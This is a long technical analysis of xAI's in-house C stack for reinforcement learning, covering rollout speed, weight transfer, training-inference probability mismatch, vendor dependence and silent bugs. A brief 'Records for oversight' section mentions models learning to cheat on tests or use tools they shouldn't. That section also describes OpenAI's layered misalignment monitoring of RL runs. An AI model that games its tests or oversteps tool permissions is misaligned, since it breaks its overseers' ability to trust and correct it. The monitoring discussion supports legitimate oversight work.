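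By Amdahl's law, if generation takes 80 per cent of a step and doubles in speed, the step becomes 1.67 times as fast. The same calculation for the published shares gives:

| Measurement | Share of time spent on generation | Gain if generation doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes*, maths | 91% | 1.83 times |
| *History Rhymes*, code | 84% | 1.72 times |
| *RollPacker* | About 70% | 1.54 times |
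| *SRT* | 65% | 1.48 times |
| *TAILROLL*, larger model | 55% | 1.38 times |
| *TAILROLL*, smaller model | 50% | 1.33 times |

These gains assume that every rollout gets faster, including the longest. In *RollPacker*'s tests, three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had 16,000. At 80 tokens a second, the top speed reported for Grok 4.5, those shorter answers take up to 14 seconds each and the longest takes 200. If the training code needs the whole batch before it can start, most GPUs finish early and wait. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation time.

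Near the end of a batch, each GPU may be working on only a few long answers, so an engine that is fast with few requests is more valuable here than in ordinary serving. Megakernels have their largest advantage when there are few requests, and C could also save some time then by removing gaps between kernels. If the longest answer finishes 1.5 times as fast, so does the batch. *TAILROLL* points out that spreading the work more evenly over the GPUs can't achieve this, because one long answer still takes as long as before.

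Changes to the method can also shorten the wait. *BubbleSpec* (2026) describes a system in which idle GPUs start on the next batch early. Because the model then changes, the system doesn't train on these early answers but uses them as drafts for speculative decoding. Like most other ways of shortening the wait, this doesn't require writing an inference engine from scratch.

A fast engine helps less when much of a rollout is spent waiting for tools. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) notes that in tasks such as software engineering and web browsing, most of the delay comes from test environments and outside services. If a three-hour rollout consists of one hour of generation and two hours of running tests, doubling the engine's speed shortens the rollout only to two and a half hours. xAI weighted Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning toward problems that take many hours. If it did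 the same for Grok 4.8, the speed of the test machines may matter as much as that of the new engine.

### Sending the new weights

At one byte per parameter, sending Grok 4.8's weights would take 25 seconds through one 800-gigabit network card, or about 0.35 seconds if all 72 cards in a GB300 rack each sent a different part.

Real transfers take longer, some much longer. Perhaps the best-known large test is in *fabric-lib* (2025), which reports moving the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems had needed 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a much smaller transfer that took over ten times as long as the Kimi K2 transfer. Jiang and colleagues at Meta and Harvard tested their transfer library with Miles, the open-source framework that combines SGLang and Megatron.

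| System | Weights sent | Receiving GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fabric-lib* | 1 trillion parameters, converted to 8 bits | 128 | 1.2 seconds |
| Miles, standard method | 61 gigabytes | 16 | 3.6 seconds |
| Miles with WeightBridge | 61 gigabytes | 16 | 0.18 seconds |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 260 gigabytes | 24 | 15 to 18 seconds |

In *FlashNext-RL*, sending the weights over the network to each receiving machine took only about 0.7 seconds. Gathering, converting and loading them took most of the remaining time. In *fabric-lib*, one GPU spent 0.52 of its 1.23 seconds reassembling weights that the training software had split up and 0.36 waiting for other GPUs.

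The weights must be converted because training and inference store them differently. Training may divide the layers into pipeline stages, while inference spreads the experts across a rack. Many frameworks send the whole model to every inference machine, including the parts that machine doesn't use, to avoid working out which GPU needs which weights.

xAI can now design both layouts together. Its engineers could write a fixed plan that lists which numbers each training GPU sends to which inference GPU, and a single kernel could convert them on the way. This would replace the converter between JAX and SGLang that they probably had to maintain. But they would still need some conversion, since a layout that suits large training batches is usually a poor one for fast answers.

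A lab can also get a fast transfer without writing both programs itself. Jiang and colleagues gave an AI coding agent their library and a copy of Miles, and the agent connected the two in about 25 minutes. On a trillion-parameter model and 512 GPUs, their method took 2.12 times the shortest time the network allowed. The library doesn't yet support changing the number format during the transfer. It came out in September 2026, when xAI was already training Grok 4.8 on its new stack.

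How much time xAI can save depends on how often it sends weights. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ByteDance's transfer system, puts the usual interval at a few minutes to tens of minutes. A 15-second transfer would take up only 2.5 per cent of a ten-minute step. But Jiang and colleagues found that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27 per cent of the time waiting for weights. Removing a 27 per cent wait would make the run 1.37 times as fast.

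A transfer system for a large cluster must also handle machine failures. In the usual broadcast, all GPUs belong to a fixed group, so one failed machine can stop the transfer for the whole group. In ByteDance's system, an inference machine can fetch the weights from any other machine that already has them, including after a restart. On 1,024 GPUs, the system reduced waiting time by up to a factor of 6.7 compared with a broadcast through Nvidia's NCCL. If xAI generates rollouts on tens of thousands of GPUs, it has to build or adopt a similar system.

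### Same weights, different probabilities

The inference engine generates the rollouts, but the formula for the update assumes that they come from the model as the training code computes it. Even with identical weights and text, the two programs can give the next token slightly different probabilities, which is called the training-inference mismatch.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how large the mismatch between the two kinds of software can be. They compared vLLM with PyTorch's fully sharded data parallelism, which is used for training, on Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave 0. Because of the mismatch, the model was trained "off-policy", on answers from a slightly different model, even though engineers thought the training was "on-policy", on the current model's own answers.

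The usual remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio

$$k_t = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{infer}}(y_t)}$$

If the training code gives a token a probability of 30 per cent and the inference engine gives it 25 per cent, the engine produces the token too rarely. Each occurrence therefore counts 1.2 times. For a whole answer of $T$ tokens, the ratios multiply:

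$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} k_t = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{train}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{infer}}(y_t)\right]\right)$$

Small differences between the two log-probabilities can add up over a long answer. If they differ by 0.001 at every token, always in the same direction, the total difference after 10,000 tokens is 10. The probabilities that the two programs compute for the whole answer then differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

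Random differences of that size would mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.1 over 10,000 tokens, a factor of 1.1. But they never cancel completely, because the inference engine also picks the tokens. Tokens whose probability it sets too high come up slightly too often, so on average it gives the chosen token a higher log-probability than the training code does. This average gap is the KL divergence. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported values of around 0.001 in a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the gap would accumulate to a factor of about 60 over the run's longest answers, which had 4,096 tokens.

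Ratios this extreme make importance sampling unstable, since a few tokens or answers can dominate an update. Yao and colleagues therefore cap the ratio for each token. With a cap of 2, a ratio of 1.2 stays the same, but a ratio of 50 becomes 2. The cap makes updates steadier but leaves some of the error uncorrected. It clearly improved training on the 32-billion-parameter model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller mismatch, it didn't always help, according to the lecture *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The lecture also reports that the largest gaps grow with the length of the answer and with the difference in how the two programs divide the model. Both are likely to be large for Grok.

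### Where the differences come from

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A matrix multiplication adds thousands of numbers for each entry of the result, and two kernels that add them in different orders produce slightly different answers.

Even the same kernel can give different results for the same request, depending on how many other requests the engine is handling at that moment. When the batch is large, each of a GPU's processors can compute complete entries alone. A small batch would leave some processors idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several of them, which changes the order of the additions.

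Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

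The number format determines how much these differences matter. Most companies train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of values but is imprecise. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

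They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. With a sound training method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16 without a correction, accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Capping the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent but didn't prevent the collapse. A stricter method, which ignores a whole answer if its ratio is too large, was stable but slow and reached 95 per cent. Training in FP16 reached 99 per cent.

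FP16 may be harder to use in a model the size of Grok 4.8, because it can't represent numbers above about 65,500. Qi and colleagues consider this solvable. They also tried training in BF16 and running inference in 32 bits, which was stable too but made inference nearly three times slower.

Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem because each layer sends a token only to the few experts with the highest scores. A tiny rounding difference can switch the token to another expert and change everything that follows. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that such switches greatly increase the number of extreme disagreements.

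They also found a weakness in using the same cap for every token. If the odds of a token are twice as high in the training code as in the inference engine, the ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\times 2$$

where $p$ is the training code's probability. For a token with a probability of 10 per cent this gives 1.9, but for one with 99 per cent it gives 1.01. A fixed cap therefore falls mostly on unlikely tokens, even when the programs disagree just as much about likely ones. Yu and colleagues lower the cap as the probability rises. This gave the best average score on five maths benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

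### Would one codebase cure the mismatch?

Shared code can remove the mismatch completely, at least in small systems. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training software and adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Its probabilities match the training software's to the last bit.

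The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved until step 280, but its training score then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. On a set of competition maths problems, the vLLM run finished at 0.067 and the VeXact run at 0.534. Since only the inference engine differed, the mismatch alone must have caused the vLLM run's decline.

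A test on a smaller model shows how this can happen. An update moved 17.3 per cent of the tokens' probabilities in the wrong direction when the model generated with vLLM, but moved all of them in the right direction when it generated with VeXact.

If xAI uses one set of kernels for training and inference, it removes one major cause of the mismatch between them. Its old setup, with one version of each model in JAX and another in PyTorch, was close to the worst case. Engineers who write both programs can also trace a mismatch to a particular kernel and fix it, without worrying that an SGLang update will bring it back.

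Two programs in one codebase don't automatically use the same kernels. vLLM (2025) explains that training and inference usually run completely different kernels, because training works on thousands of tokens at once while inference generates one token at a time for each request. An engineer who wants the fastest code for each will write separate kernels in C++, as others have done in Python-based systems. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other causes of numerical mismatch that shared kernels don't remove, including using different GPU models and splitting a layer over a different number of GPUs, which changes the order in which their results are added.

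Matching can also slow generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 with fixed-order kernels, after some optimisation. If generation takes 80 per cent of a step, a slowdown like that would make the whole step about 1.5 times as long, cancelling most of the gain from an engine that is twice as fast. Better kernels can reduce the slowdown. According to the VeXact paper, DeepSeek developed fast kernels of this type for DeepSeek-V4. Still, *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that the push for faster inference itself creates the mismatch. For example, running Grok 4.8 in 4 bits would speed up its rollouts, but the results would differ from those of a training program that uses 8 or 16 bits.

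Open-source engines also offer modes for matching inference to training. SGLang's deterministic mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). It makes SGLang's own results consistent, but matching them in training requires matching kernels in the training code as well. vLLM's developers have demonstrated reinforcement learning in which the results from vLLM and TorchTitan match exactly. Miles reuses SGLang's choice of experts in training. None of these was made for JAX on Nvidia GPUs, so xAI would have had to adapt them or change its training framework.

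Exact agreement may not be necessary. In the VeXact tests, capping ratios and discarding answers together came close to the exact engine on a small model. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) reports that making the updates smaller late in training was enough to suppress the mismatch in Qwen3-4B. Corrections like these take far less work than a new stack, but someone has to tune them, and it is hard to tell whether the settings are right without an exact engine to compare against. A single codebase would make such an engine easier to build, even if xAI used it only for tests.

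### Training on older rollouts

Waiting for the longest answers wastes so much time that many companies run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The inference engine keeps generating while the training code works on finished rollouts. *Unleashing Efficient Asynchronous RL Post-Training via Staleness-Constrained Rollout Coordination* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recent trend. The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model. If a rollout takes three hours and the training code updates the weights every ten minutes, the model has changed 18 times by the time the rollout finishes.

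Old weights create the same kind of probability ratio as rounding differences. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separated the two effects by running the old weights through the training code. In its short runs, the mismatch from rounding stayed about the same. The mismatch from old weights grew with every update, and the errors it caused made the next updates worse.

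Qwen3-0.6B was trained on number puzzles for 40 steps. The inference engine used current weights in 8 bits in one set of runs, and 16-bit weights from before training in the other. The table gives the share of test puzzles the model solved after training. The model solved 8.2 per cent before training and 46.5 per cent after training on fresh 16-bit rollouts. "Score centering" is a correction that removes the part of the update that comes from the average score instead of from differences between tokens.

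| Correction | 8-bit rollouts | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Corrections repaired nearly all the damage from the 8-bit format but only part of the damage from old weights. Weights that stay 40 steps out of date are an extreme case, and a larger model or a different method may tolerate them better. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports successful training with rollouts from a model more than 400 updates out of date. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed RollPacker, prefer to keep the rollouts fresh. They warn that loosening the link between generation and training can harm accuracy, and they handle the long answers by batching them differently.

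Fast weight transfer makes this trade-off easier, because the inference engine can load new weights more often. But transferring them in the background isn't always better. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the average GPU lost 0.14 seconds when everything stopped for the transfer, and 0.61 seconds when the weights went through CPU memory so that work could continue. Running the two stages at the same time doesn't remove all the idle time in generation either. In *TAILROLL*'s tests, some inference GPUs still had to wait for others to finish.

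xAI was already training on long rollouts while learning continued when it made Grok 4.5, so the rewrite didn't introduce asynchronous training. A shared codebase can't make old rollouts fresh. It can only help indirectly, through faster generation and faster transfers, and by leaving old weights as the only source of mismatch to correct.

xAI hasn't said which of these benefits it wanted. Musk's one stated aim, in the May replies reported by Tesla North, was fast, simultaneous reinforcement learning on the same block of Nvidia hardware. "Simultaneous" could mean that generation and training run at the same time, or that several models learn at once. In either case the aim was speed, and Musk doesn't seem to have mentioned matching probabilities at all.

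## What control does xAI gain, and what does it give up?

With its own stack, xAI can change almost any of the software that runs on top of Nvidia's without having to fit the change into someone else's project. It gives up the outside help that came with JAX and SGLang, and it still depends on Nvidia, probably more than before.

### What ownership adds

Replacing JAX and SGLang gives xAI limited new freedom, because it could already modify both without permission from Google or SGLang's developers. They are open source, and their licence lets a company keep its changes secret. But a company that changes its own copy has to merge every new public version into it, which takes longer the more the two differ. JAX's compiler, XLA, is also large and built for many kinds of program, so a change that speeds up one pipeline can slow down something else. With private software, engineers only have to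 check that xAI's own models still work.

Owning the software probably matters more in training than in inference. JAX made complicated pipelines awkward, whereas SGLang's scheduler is ordinary Python, which a good engineer can read and rewrite without modifying a compiler.

Fitting the code to one cluster also saves work, because xAI can assume racks of 72 GPUs everywhere and plan the transfers in advance, while a general program must also handle servers of eight. But SpaceX keeps changing how much of the cluster xAI can use. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported new agreements to rent out capacity at both Colossus sites, and a further $6.7 billion of six-month cloud contracts due to begin in October. Each time a customer takes over some racks, xAI has to fit its layout to those that remain.

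xAI could already keep its methods secret under the old licences, but it had to show some of them to outsiders to get help. If Nvidia's engineers really spent two years speeding up xAI's JAX code, they must have learned a good deal about the shape of its models. Fewer outsiders need to know that now. Departing employees are harder to control, and both of SGLang's creators have already left xAI.

Finding faults should become easier. In a C program, the line that starts a late transfer is in the source code, so an engineer doesn't have to work out why XLA put it there. But a compiler still translates that code for the GPU. Karpathy had to read assembly code to discover that Nvidia's compiler was loading data in small pieces, and if xAI calls cuBLAS, it can't inspect that library's source code.

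### The price of private code

Without automatic gradients, every new kind of layer takes more work to try. xAI could reduce that work by testing ideas on small models in JAX or PyTorch and rewriting only the successful ones in C++. If researchers tried 50 ideas, two of them worked, and each handwritten version took an engineer a week, this would cut the time spent on handwritten versions from 50 weeks to two.

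This arrangement brings back some of the duplication that the rewrite could remove. xAI would need one version of each model for research and another for production, and would have to check that they match. AI coding tools make the second version much less work to write than it would have been a few years ago, but engineers still have to test it at full scale.

xAI also has to find its own speedups. In two months of 2026, SGLang's throughput with DeepSeek-V4 on the GB300 rose about fivefold, thanks to work that SGLang's users got for free. xAI's engineers can still read the public code and copy kernels from it, but they have to notice each improvement and adapt it to a different program.

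Staff may be the hardest part to replace, because nobody outside xAI knows its C stack, whereas an engineer who already knows JAX or SGLang can be useful to a new employer within days. The company has also lost a great deal of experience. *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack* (Banks, 2026) reports that executives from SpaceX and Tesla graded the staff who remained after the founders left and dismissed those who fell short. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Cursor's team said it would work on Grok. They had to learn xAI's systems while its engineers were still rewriting them.

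SpaceX may also want back the Starlink and Starship engineers who helped write the stack. But hiring is easier in one respect, because SpaceX already employs many C and C++ programmers.

### Nvidia is still underneath

The rewrite changes who can fix each layer of the stack:

| Layer | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Model code and gradients | xAI, using JAX and PyTorch | xAI |
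| Memory plans and order of work | XLA and SGLang | xAI |
| Matrix multiplication and collectives | Mostly Nvidia's libraries and open-source kernels | xAI or Nvidia, depending on what xAI rewrote |
| GPU compiler and driver | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Chips and NVLink | Nvidia | Nvidia |

Musk has made dependence on the bottom two layers company policy. On the August call, about ten weeks after he announced the C stack, he said that SpaceX would build "exclusively on NVIDIA" from then on because he considered the coming Vera Rubin architecture the best. He also said SpaceX expected to receive a "very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027 (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*).

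eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Going Exclusive With Nvidia for AI Compute* (2026) warns that relying on one supplier exposes SpaceX to production delays. It also weakens SpaceX's position when it negotiates prices. A company whose models run in JAX can at least threaten to buy Google's TPUs, since the same program can run on them once engineers have tuned its kernels. For xAI, a move to TPUs would now mean replacing the CUDA kernels, the communication code and whatever else assumes Nvidia's hardware.

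Musk didn't give the software as a reason for choosing Nvidia, and xAI was already training on Nvidia chips when it used JAX. The C stack makes that choice harder to reverse, but that matters little to xAI as long as Nvidia's chips remain the best ones SpaceX can buy in large numbers.

### The move to Vera Rubin

The new stack will soon have to run on machines that its engineers didn't design it for. Musk told investors that SpaceX would have just over 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026, and closer to 10 than to 5 a year later. If all the added capacity is Vera Rubin, it will make up about three quarters of the total or more by the end of 2027. Later in the call, Musk gave a higher target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling. His schedules often slip, and SpaceX will rent some of the machines to customers who bring their own software. Even so, the GB300 cluster in his May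 post could be a small part of SpaceX's fleet within a year or two.

Some of the code should move easily to Vera Rubin. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the same as a GB300 rack, so a layout that gives each pipeline stage one rack could stay as it is. The C code that runs on CPUs mostly just needs recompiling.

The fastest kernels are harder to move to new chips, so the more of Nvidia's libraries xAI has replaced, the more its code depends on one generation of Nvidia's chips. Blackwell GPUs don't support the H100's special matrix instructions, so developers had to rewrite their best H100 kernels. If xAI wrote its own matrix multiplication for the GB300, it may have to rewrite it for Vera Rubin, whereas Nvidia will do much of that work if xAI calls cuBLAS.

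A new chip also requires new measurements for the schedule. Suppose a multiplication takes 9 milliseconds on the old chip and a transfer that runs at the same time takes 8, so the transfer adds no time. If the new chip does arithmetic three times as fast but its links are only twice as fast, the multiplication takes 3 milliseconds and the transfer takes 4. The GPU then waits for a quarter of the step, and the step is 2.25 times as fast instead of 3. Engineers would have to find other work to fill the gap or divide the model differently. JAX users have this problem too, but engineers at Google and Nvidia solve part of it for all of them.

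During the change, xAI will have to support two generations of chips. The Next Web reported that SpaceX's newer sites contain only Blackwell chips, which suits a program written for one kind of machine. It also described communication delays between Colossus 1 and two campuses more than ten miles away. If xAI keeps each training run within one site and one chip generation, it avoids these delays and doesn't have to mix chips within a run, but it needs a separate layout for each cluster and can't easily combine clusters for a very large run.

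Nvidia's new CPUs could help xAI without any change to the GPU code. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that SpaceXAI would use its Vera CPUs for the work that AI agents do between calls to a model, such as running code. It said these tasks finish up to 1.8 times as fast as on x86 processors, which most servers use. In a three-hour rollout with two hours of tests and one hour of inference, that could save about 53 minutes, while an inference engine twice as fast would save 30.

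SpaceX also plans to put an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72 into its Starmind satellites, and Musk wants to use the same simplified design on the ground. NVIDIA says the goal is to keep a common architecture and software ecosystem in both places. xAI could then use much of its inference engine in orbit, but it would need to change its recovery code because nobody can replace a broken GPU there.

### How far other developers have gone

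Most large AI developers write some of their own low-level software, but usually keep a general framework around it.

| Developer | General software | Known in-house work |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | PyTorch and vLLM | Training framework, kernels, communication between experts, pipeline schedules |
| Meta | PyTorch, which began at Meta | Modified NCCL, recovery from failures |
| OpenAI | PyTorch | Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels |
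| Google | Its own JAX and XLA | Most layers, including the TPU chips |
| Anthropic, on Amazon's chips | Amazon's kernel language | Inference engine and kernels |

DeepSeek is the most useful comparison because it also describes its training framework as built from the ground up. But in April 2025 it explained that this framework relied on PyTorch and that its inference engine was a heavily modified copy of vLLM. Musk's "from scratch" software could also depend on a large existing framework, although he did name JAX and SGLang as replaced.

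DeepSeek said it decided not to publish its whole inference engine because its copy of vLLM had drifted far from the public version, depended on the company's internal systems, and would have taken more people to maintain than it could spare. It published separate components instead, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for communication between experts. SGLang uses DeepGEMM, so DeepSeek gets outside testing and fixes for that component while keeping the rest of its engine private. xAI could do the same with a few of its kernels.

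Anthropic comes closer to what xAI has done. According to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), it runs a custom inference engine on Amazon's Trainium chips and writes all its own kernels for them. Amazon instead used a private copy of vLLM to run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. Bedrock has to offer many companies' models, whereas Anthropic's engine, like xAI's, only has to run the company's own. This makes xAI's decision to replace SGLang easier to understand.

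But Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It has to do some low-level work separately for each, though it can then use whichever supplier has capacity. xAI has taken on the work of writing custom code without gaining that choice of suppliers.

Kernel engineers and researchers want to program chips differently, as Amazon's Trainium3 shows. A program can treat Trainium3's cores individually, in pairs, or in groups of eight. Patel and colleagues write that expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want single cores or pairs, which give finer control, while most researchers prefer to program eight cores as one. Amazon supported single cores and pairs first and planned to add groups of eight in mid-2026. xAI's stack also favours expert kernel engineers, and its researchers may need a simpler layer on top of the C code.

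Google owns every layer that xAI now controls, as well as the chips, and has kept Python as the top layer. Owning the stack evidently doesn't require giving up automatic gradients. xAI could eventually build a private version of part of JAX, with a small Python interface where researchers describe a model and a program that generates the C++ code.

### What JAX and SGLang lose

Losing xAI hurts JAX on Nvidia GPUs more than JAX as a whole. Google needs JAX for its TPUs, so it has good reason to keep developing it. The GPU version depends heavily on Nvidia's engineers, and gentic.news, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that they have lost their biggest customer for it. Nvidia could now move some of those engineers to Megatron, which is faster than JAX in Nvidia's own tests. Faults that appear only on tens of thousands of GPUs may also take longer to find without xAI, because other companies' published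 tests of JAX on GPUs are much smaller.

JAX may gain users on other chips. Amazon planned to publish its software for Trainium in stages, beginning with PyTorch support and kernel libraries and later adding its XLA compiler and JAX software. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia's advantage comes from millions of outside developers who contribute to the software around its chips, and that Amazon wants to build a similar community. xAI is instead moving to a private stack, and its improvements to that stack help nobody else unless it publishes them.

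SGLang is probably less exposed. It loses a user that ran it on more than 100,000 GPUs, and with that user a chance to find faults that don't appear on small clusters. But some of its developers now have their own company, RadixArk, and the project kept adding support for large models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1, after Musk announced a C inference engine in May. Losing xAI would harm SGLang more if other large developers also wrote private engines.

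### Records for oversight

A reinforcement learning stack also determines what people can find out about a model's behaviour during training. A model may learn to cheat on its tests or use tools it shouldn't, and the evidence is in the rollouts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as a method, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that begins with activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the numbers inside the model as it runs. A model then reviews the agent's work, another agent investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation follows before humans respond. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But METR, an independent evaluator that tested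 the system, reported in October that OpenAI wasn't monitoring these runs when METR's tests began.

This kind of monitoring requires the inference engine to save complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning and every tool call and its result. The engine also has to record which weights produced which tokens, because a three-hour rollout can continue through many weight updates. The text takes up little space, but each saved copy of Grok 4.8's weights takes five terabytes at 16 bits, so keeping 1,000 versions would take five petabytes.

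Probes need access to the model's internal states. Suppose a layer describes each token with 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, and a GPU processes 10,000 tokens a second. Saving those numbers would produce 200 megabytes a second for that one layer. A simple probe inside the engine could instead reduce them to one score per token with about 20,000 operations, which is negligible next to the billions a large model needs for each token. But engineers have to build support for the probe into the engine, and that is harder with a megakernel that never writes the intermediate results to memory. SGLang has an option to return a model's internal states, and xAI would have to write its own equivalent.

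Repeatable runs let investigators recreate a suspicious rollout and change one detail to see whether the behaviour persists. Repeatability requires kernels that do their arithmetic in a fixed order, which can slow generation. Investigators can also run the saved text through the saved weights again, which takes less compute and recovers nearly the same internal states without having to regenerate the same answer.

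xAI can build all of this into its own stack more easily than into someone else's, and it is cheaper to do so while the code is still new. Musk's stated aim of speed gives no indication of how much of it xAI has built.

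## What can go wrong in such a rewrite?

Silent faults are probably the biggest technical risk in replacing JAX and SGLang. A program with a wrong gradient or a faulty sampler doesn't crash, which would alert its engineers. It keeps running and produces a working model that is a little worse than it should be, and it may take months for anyone to notice.

### Errors that leave a working model

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that found 11 known silent errors and three new ones even in Nvidia's Megatron, which many companies use for training. In one case, when several GPUs split a model's vocabulary between them, a wrong mask made them look up the wrong vectors for some words. The loss still fell almost as it should. It took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3 per cent from that of a correct program, and engineers often dismiss gaps of a few per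 cent.

Some errors would be even harder to see. If xAI trained 190 copies of Grok 4.8 side by side and its all-reduce left one of them out, the loss would look normal even though the run was wasting about half a per cent of its computing power.

Most silent errors seem to lie outside the code that defines the model. *torchtest2* (2026) found 27 silent bugs in two public collections of real bugs, and a tool that tests only the model could not have caught 21 of them. Those 21 included a compiler bug, data lost in transfers between GPUs, and a training loop that never reset its gradients to zero. xAI has rewritten much of the code around the model, and far fewer people have used its version than have used Megatron.

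### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Inference software can also fail silently. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in late August and early September.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, complete by 18 September |
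| A wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New sampling code exposed an XLA bug | Late August | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first, it affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change then sent more traffic to those servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

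The wrong setting on the TPU servers gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault is the most relevant to xAI because it followed a rewrite. To pick the next token, Anthropic's software first found the most likely candidates. An exact search was slow because the vocabulary was spread over many TPU chips, so the software used an approximate one. It also calculated probabilities in 16 bits, while XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely one. If the candidates had probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, losing the first would raise the other two to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent.

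In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for dropped tokens. The following August, its engineers rewrote the sampling code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also hidden a second bug, in which the approximate search returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough, and did more of the calculation in 32 bits.

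xAI's old software presumably contained workarounds too, some of them perhaps written by Nvidia's engineers or by people who have since left. A team that starts from scratch discards them all, including those that nobody wrote down. Some will no longer be necessary, since they dealt with bugs in JAX or SGLang. Others may have dealt with the behaviour of the chips, which hasn't changed.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If one token in 1,000 is wrong, 63 per cent of 1,000-token answers contain at least one error, but test scores hardly change if the model corrects most of these errors as it continues. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the faulty conversations. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

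InfoQ also quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who noted that Anthropic's published test for the XLA bug only printed its output, and that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A unit test could have compared the approximate search with an exact one for many batch sizes.

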